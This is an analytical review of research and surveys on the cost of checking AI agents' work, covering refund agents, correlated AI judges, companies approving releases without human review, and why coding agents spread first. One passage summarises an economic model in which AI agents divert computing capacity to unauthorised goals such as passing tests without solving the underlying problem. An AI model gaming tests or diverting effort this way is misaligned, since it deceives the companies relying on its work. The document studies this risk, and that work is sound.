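AI has made some checks much faster. A language model checked every step of a simulated refund in about ten seconds, and Claude wrote proofs for 123 software libraries in a few weeks. These examples seem to contradict the idea that verification depends on scarce human time.

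Catalini and colleagues avoid part of this objection by how they define verification. Once software can measure whether work passes a check, as with a unit test, they count the check as execution instead of verification. Human verification then always looks scarce, because it includes only what software can't yet check. This definition may be useful for describing the remaining work, but a company can't use it to determine whether software can replace some of its reviewers.

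Their stronger reply is that an agent and an AI checker trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, in which case the checker's approval creates false confidence. Experiments only partly support this. With the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, a second AI judge would still catch more than half of the wrong refunds that the first one missed. The reply also doesn't apply to checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment, such as a database lookup or a proof checker.

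Adding more AI judges can't make up for missing evidence, such as who cracked a lid, and companies would still have to wait just as long for the result of a ten-year supply contract.

Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools can make human checking cheaper by condensing an agent's behaviour into signals that experts can process. If these tools improved as fast as the agents, the measurability gap need not widen. Their prediction that it will widen therefore depends on how quickly each of the two costs falls, and they assume the answer by using formulas in which computing power reduces only one of them.

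Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to become skilled checkers. Employees learn to spot a strange refund by deciding thousands of ordinary ones, and new employees lose that practice if an agent takes over the ordinary cases. They call this the Missing Junior Loop. As evidence, they cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that fewer young people are getting the experience, though it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check.

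Experienced employees also speed up their own replacement, because companies can train agents on their corrections. But companies could use the same corrections to calibrate an AI judge, so the corrections can reduce the cost of both checking and automation.

### What companies gain from paying for verification

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026) uses a model to examine companies' incentives more closely. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the model, each company's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the underlying problem. The agent's objective includes both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

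As agents divert more capacity across the economy, a loss that destroys part of every company's output becomes more likely. No single company has much effect on that probability, so each treats it as fixed when deciding how much AI capacity to buy.

In an extension of the model, companies can pay for verification that reduces their agents' incentive to divert capacity. If they all do this, the agents do more useful work, so companies want more employees and wages rise. Higher wages make extra AI work less profitable, so the agents shift some capacity back to the unauthorised task. Spending more on verification therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off. It can if companies coordinate to move a small amount of money from AI capacity to verification, because this reduces diversion and the risk of a shared loss without sacrificing useful production.

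This result depends on agents caring about profit and responding to wages, which is a strong assumption for, say, a refund agent. Pinter also asked several language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity. Those estimates are guesses, and the low diversion is mostly an input to the calculation. Pinter's model is more useful for explaining why companies might spend too little on verification than for predicting which applications they will choose.

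Even when checking is cheap, a company may not hand work to an outside AI agent if a particular person or company has to answer for the result. Hydari and Muzaffar (*Redrawing the AI Map*, 2026) argue that what a company hands over depends on the cost of verification and on whether responsibility for the work can be transferred too. An accounting firm might let an outside agent extract figures from invoices but keep the final sign-off on the audit. It would still keep the sign-off if checks became cheaper, as long as the law or the client held it responsible.

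Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", which builds up when employees put business rules into an agent's instructions and nobody tracks them. Suppose an employee tells the refund agent to approve every claim under $20. The rule may have no owner, no test and no record of when it changed, so somebody will later have to find it and compare it with the official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples from fields such as law and auditing but don't test it against data on adoption.

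### What companies do when they can't check everything

Suppose the agent could handle 2,000 refunds a day, but the shop's reviewers need three minutes for each check and can check only 1,200. The shop could limit the agent to 1,200 refunds and have other employees decide the rest. It could let the agent handle all 2,000 and lower its standard for checking, either by leaving 800 unchecked or by cutting each check to 1.8 minutes. Or it could invest in a screen that shows the photograph, order and policy side by side, so that a proper check takes only 1.8 minutes.

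The better screen would save 40 hours of checking a day compared with three-minute checks on all 2,000 refunds. At $30 an hour, that is $1,200 a day, so a screen that cost $30,000 to build would pay for itself in 25 working days. But reviewers could reach the same speed and volume by hurrying. To find out whether they are, the shop has to measure how many errors they catch, for example by planting some.

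A company's capacity to check determines which applications it adopts only if it gives up the ones it can't check well enough. If it lowers its standard for checking instead, it still adopts them but accepts more risk. If it invests in cheaper checks, its capacity is partly its own choice.

The software company that He and colleagues studied combined the last two, with less human review and much more AI review. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave up part of an application, for example by letting an agent investigate faults but not repair them. Cases where a company gave up the whole application are much harder to find, because most studies cover only deployed systems.

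### Releases without human review

In three surveys in the summer of 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies whether they let automated tests alone approve certain low-risk changes to live systems, or are building towards this within a year. The question covers approval before a release, not checks on each refund or reply.

*The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) covers June, and *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares July and August. *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (Renascence, 2026) gives the July sample size and failure figure.

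| Survey | Respondents | Allow or plan releases without human review | Had a customer-facing failure after a system passed its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The August figure of 56% excludes companies that don't use autonomous agents, leaving about 118 respondents. If both months' respondents were random samples, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points for August and at least 8 for July's 75%. The 19-point drop between the two months would have a margin of about 12 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large.

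But VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and each survey had a different group. The August group included more people with the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), but that can't explain the drop. These buyers were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed releases in both months, and the share of them willing to do so also fell, from 88% to 61%.

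The 19-point drop is weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious, because the August survey probably reached a different kind of company. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools jumped from 31% in July to 59% in August, and companies seldom change their testing tools that quickly.

The 56% also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of companies with agents already allowed some unreviewed releases, and another 24% were building towards it. In June, 34% of respondents already allowed them, so practice may have changed little over the summer. The clearest change was the rise, from 20% in July to 42% in August, in the share of companies with agents that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future.

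The failure figures have margins of error of about 8 or 9 points, again assuming random samples. August's 61% covers only companies that test their systems before release, so the rise from 49% may partly reflect a different group of respondents. The question also counts any company with at least one failure in a year. If each agent has a 10% chance of such a failure, a company that launches ten has a 65% chance of answering yes. The figures show that companies often have customer-facing problems even after their agents pass tests, but they don't measure how often each agent fails.

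VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in the July survey, companies that had experienced these failures trusted automated tests less but were moving faster towards giving agents autonomy. The failures may not have caused the faster move towards autonomy, because companies that use more agents probably have both more failures and more plans for autonomy. But these companies knew their tests could miss serious problems, and many still planned to remove human approval. This fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that companies will deploy work they can't fully verify.

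When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most, 30% of August respondents chose human review, 26% chose monitoring of live systems, and 21% chose automated tests. These answers suggest that companies are investing in several ways to increase their checking capacity, but don't show how much they spend on each.

### Other explanations for slow adoption

Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that three-quarters of business leaders say they are adopting AI agents, but only a small minority have agents in meaningful production beyond simple chatbots. The high cost of checking agents' work is one possible reason. The other main explanations lead to different predictions.

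| Explanation | Where adoption should be lowest | What should increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much | Work that takes nearly as long to check as to do | A cheaper check, even with the same model |
| Models make too many mistakes | Tasks where models are least accurate | A better model, even with the same checks |
| Poor data access and integration | Companies with records in many separate systems | Connecting those systems |
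| Security and privacy | Work with confidential data or messages from strangers | Stricter permissions and better protection |
| AI costs too much | Tasks that people already do cheaply | Lower prices for AI |
| Weak demand | Work where customers don't want more output | More customers |

Business leaders cite security as a challenge more often than output quality. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of 603 leaders, in which 31% named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, 23% the quality of AI output, 22% unready business processes and 22% limits in their technology. The survey is well over a year old, and concern about output quality could mean either that models make too many mistakes or that companies can't find them.

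Some evidence favours integration. In an earlier article on MIT research into failed AI pilots, Fortune (2025) reports that startups were much more likely than established companies to profit from generative AI, perhaps because they had fewer entrenched processes. A contract takes as long to check at a startup as at a bank, so checking time doesn't obviously explain this difference, although startups may accept a lower standard. Companies in the research also did better with systems they bought than with ones they built. Integration could explain that, but so could cheaper checking, because a supplier can spread the cost of building good tests over many customers.

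Integration and checking are also hard to separate inside one company. If the refund agent can't read the courier's records, it will make more mistakes, and an automatic check without those records will miss those mistakes. Connecting the systems would improve both the agent and the check.

Forrester says the main obstacle is financial, because most companies can't justify putting agents into production beyond narrow gains in efficiency. That may partly reflect the time spent checking. If a tool saves only 30 seconds on a legal analysis after 25 minutes of checking, a manager who rejects it may tell a survey that the return was too low, without mentioning the checking. Forrester also describes a "trust tax", the cost of recording every autonomous action so that the company can defend it to an auditor.

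Technical leaders report problems both with models and with checking. The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren’t failing models* describes a May 2026 VentureBeat survey that asked 132 leaders which technical obstacles stop agents from reaching production or growing. The main obstacle for 24% was invented information that spreads from one step to the next, which is mostly a problem with models. Another 20% named "ghost failures", which nobody sees, and these are a problem with checking. With a sample this small, the 4-point difference means little.

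Better models have not removed the need for checks. In agent tests at Princeton, the newest models broke significantly fewer rules overall but still made incorrect charges and refunds. Weak models and poor checks often occurred together in Ahuja's results. Of the 22 setups that passed a demonstration but weren't accurate enough for production, 20 also had at least one other problem, most often a confidence score that didn't help a reviewer find the errors.

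Weak demand matters most where companies already produce more with AI. For example, the number of new phone apps rose sharply, but people's total use of new apps did not. A company facing weak demand has little reason to pay for more output, even if checking it were free.

### Why coding came early

Companies adopted AI for coding early and widely, and code is unusually easy to check. But Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 919 leaders, only partly supports the idea that easy checking explains this adoption. Of those surveyed, 72% used agents to run and release software, 56% used them for software engineering and 51% for customer support. Customer support has no check as quick and reliable as a compiler, yet its figure is only 5 percentage points below software engineering's.

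Dynatrace sells software for monitoring IT systems, so its survey may overrepresent companies that use agents for IT. The survey also counts a company as a user whether its support agent drafts replies for employees or pays customers directly, though those uses need very different checks. The figures therefore can't show whether companies give agents more freedom where checks are cheaper.

Better models probably explain why companies adopted coding agents when they did. Programmers had compilers and automatic tests for decades before they had coding agents, so easy checks weren't enough on their own. The agents spread once models could write code that often passed those tests.

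Better models don't explain as easily why coding moved ahead of legal work, since companies in both fields can buy the same models. The models may be better at coding, but that could be partly because code is easier to check. An AI developer can train a model on millions of programming problems, using tests to reward the attempts that work. Scoring millions of legal opinions is much harder. Coding also has other advantages. The material is already digital, programmers can build tools for their own work, and they can correct most mistakes before a customer sees them.

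Tests don't check everything a company wants from code, as METR found when maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed them. Companies adopted coding agents anyway because they could also rely on AI reviewers, staged releases and quick repairs. A law firm with too few lawyers to check its contract opinions has fewer alternatives. It can't run an opinion against a test suite, and it may learn of a mistake only when the contract reaches court.
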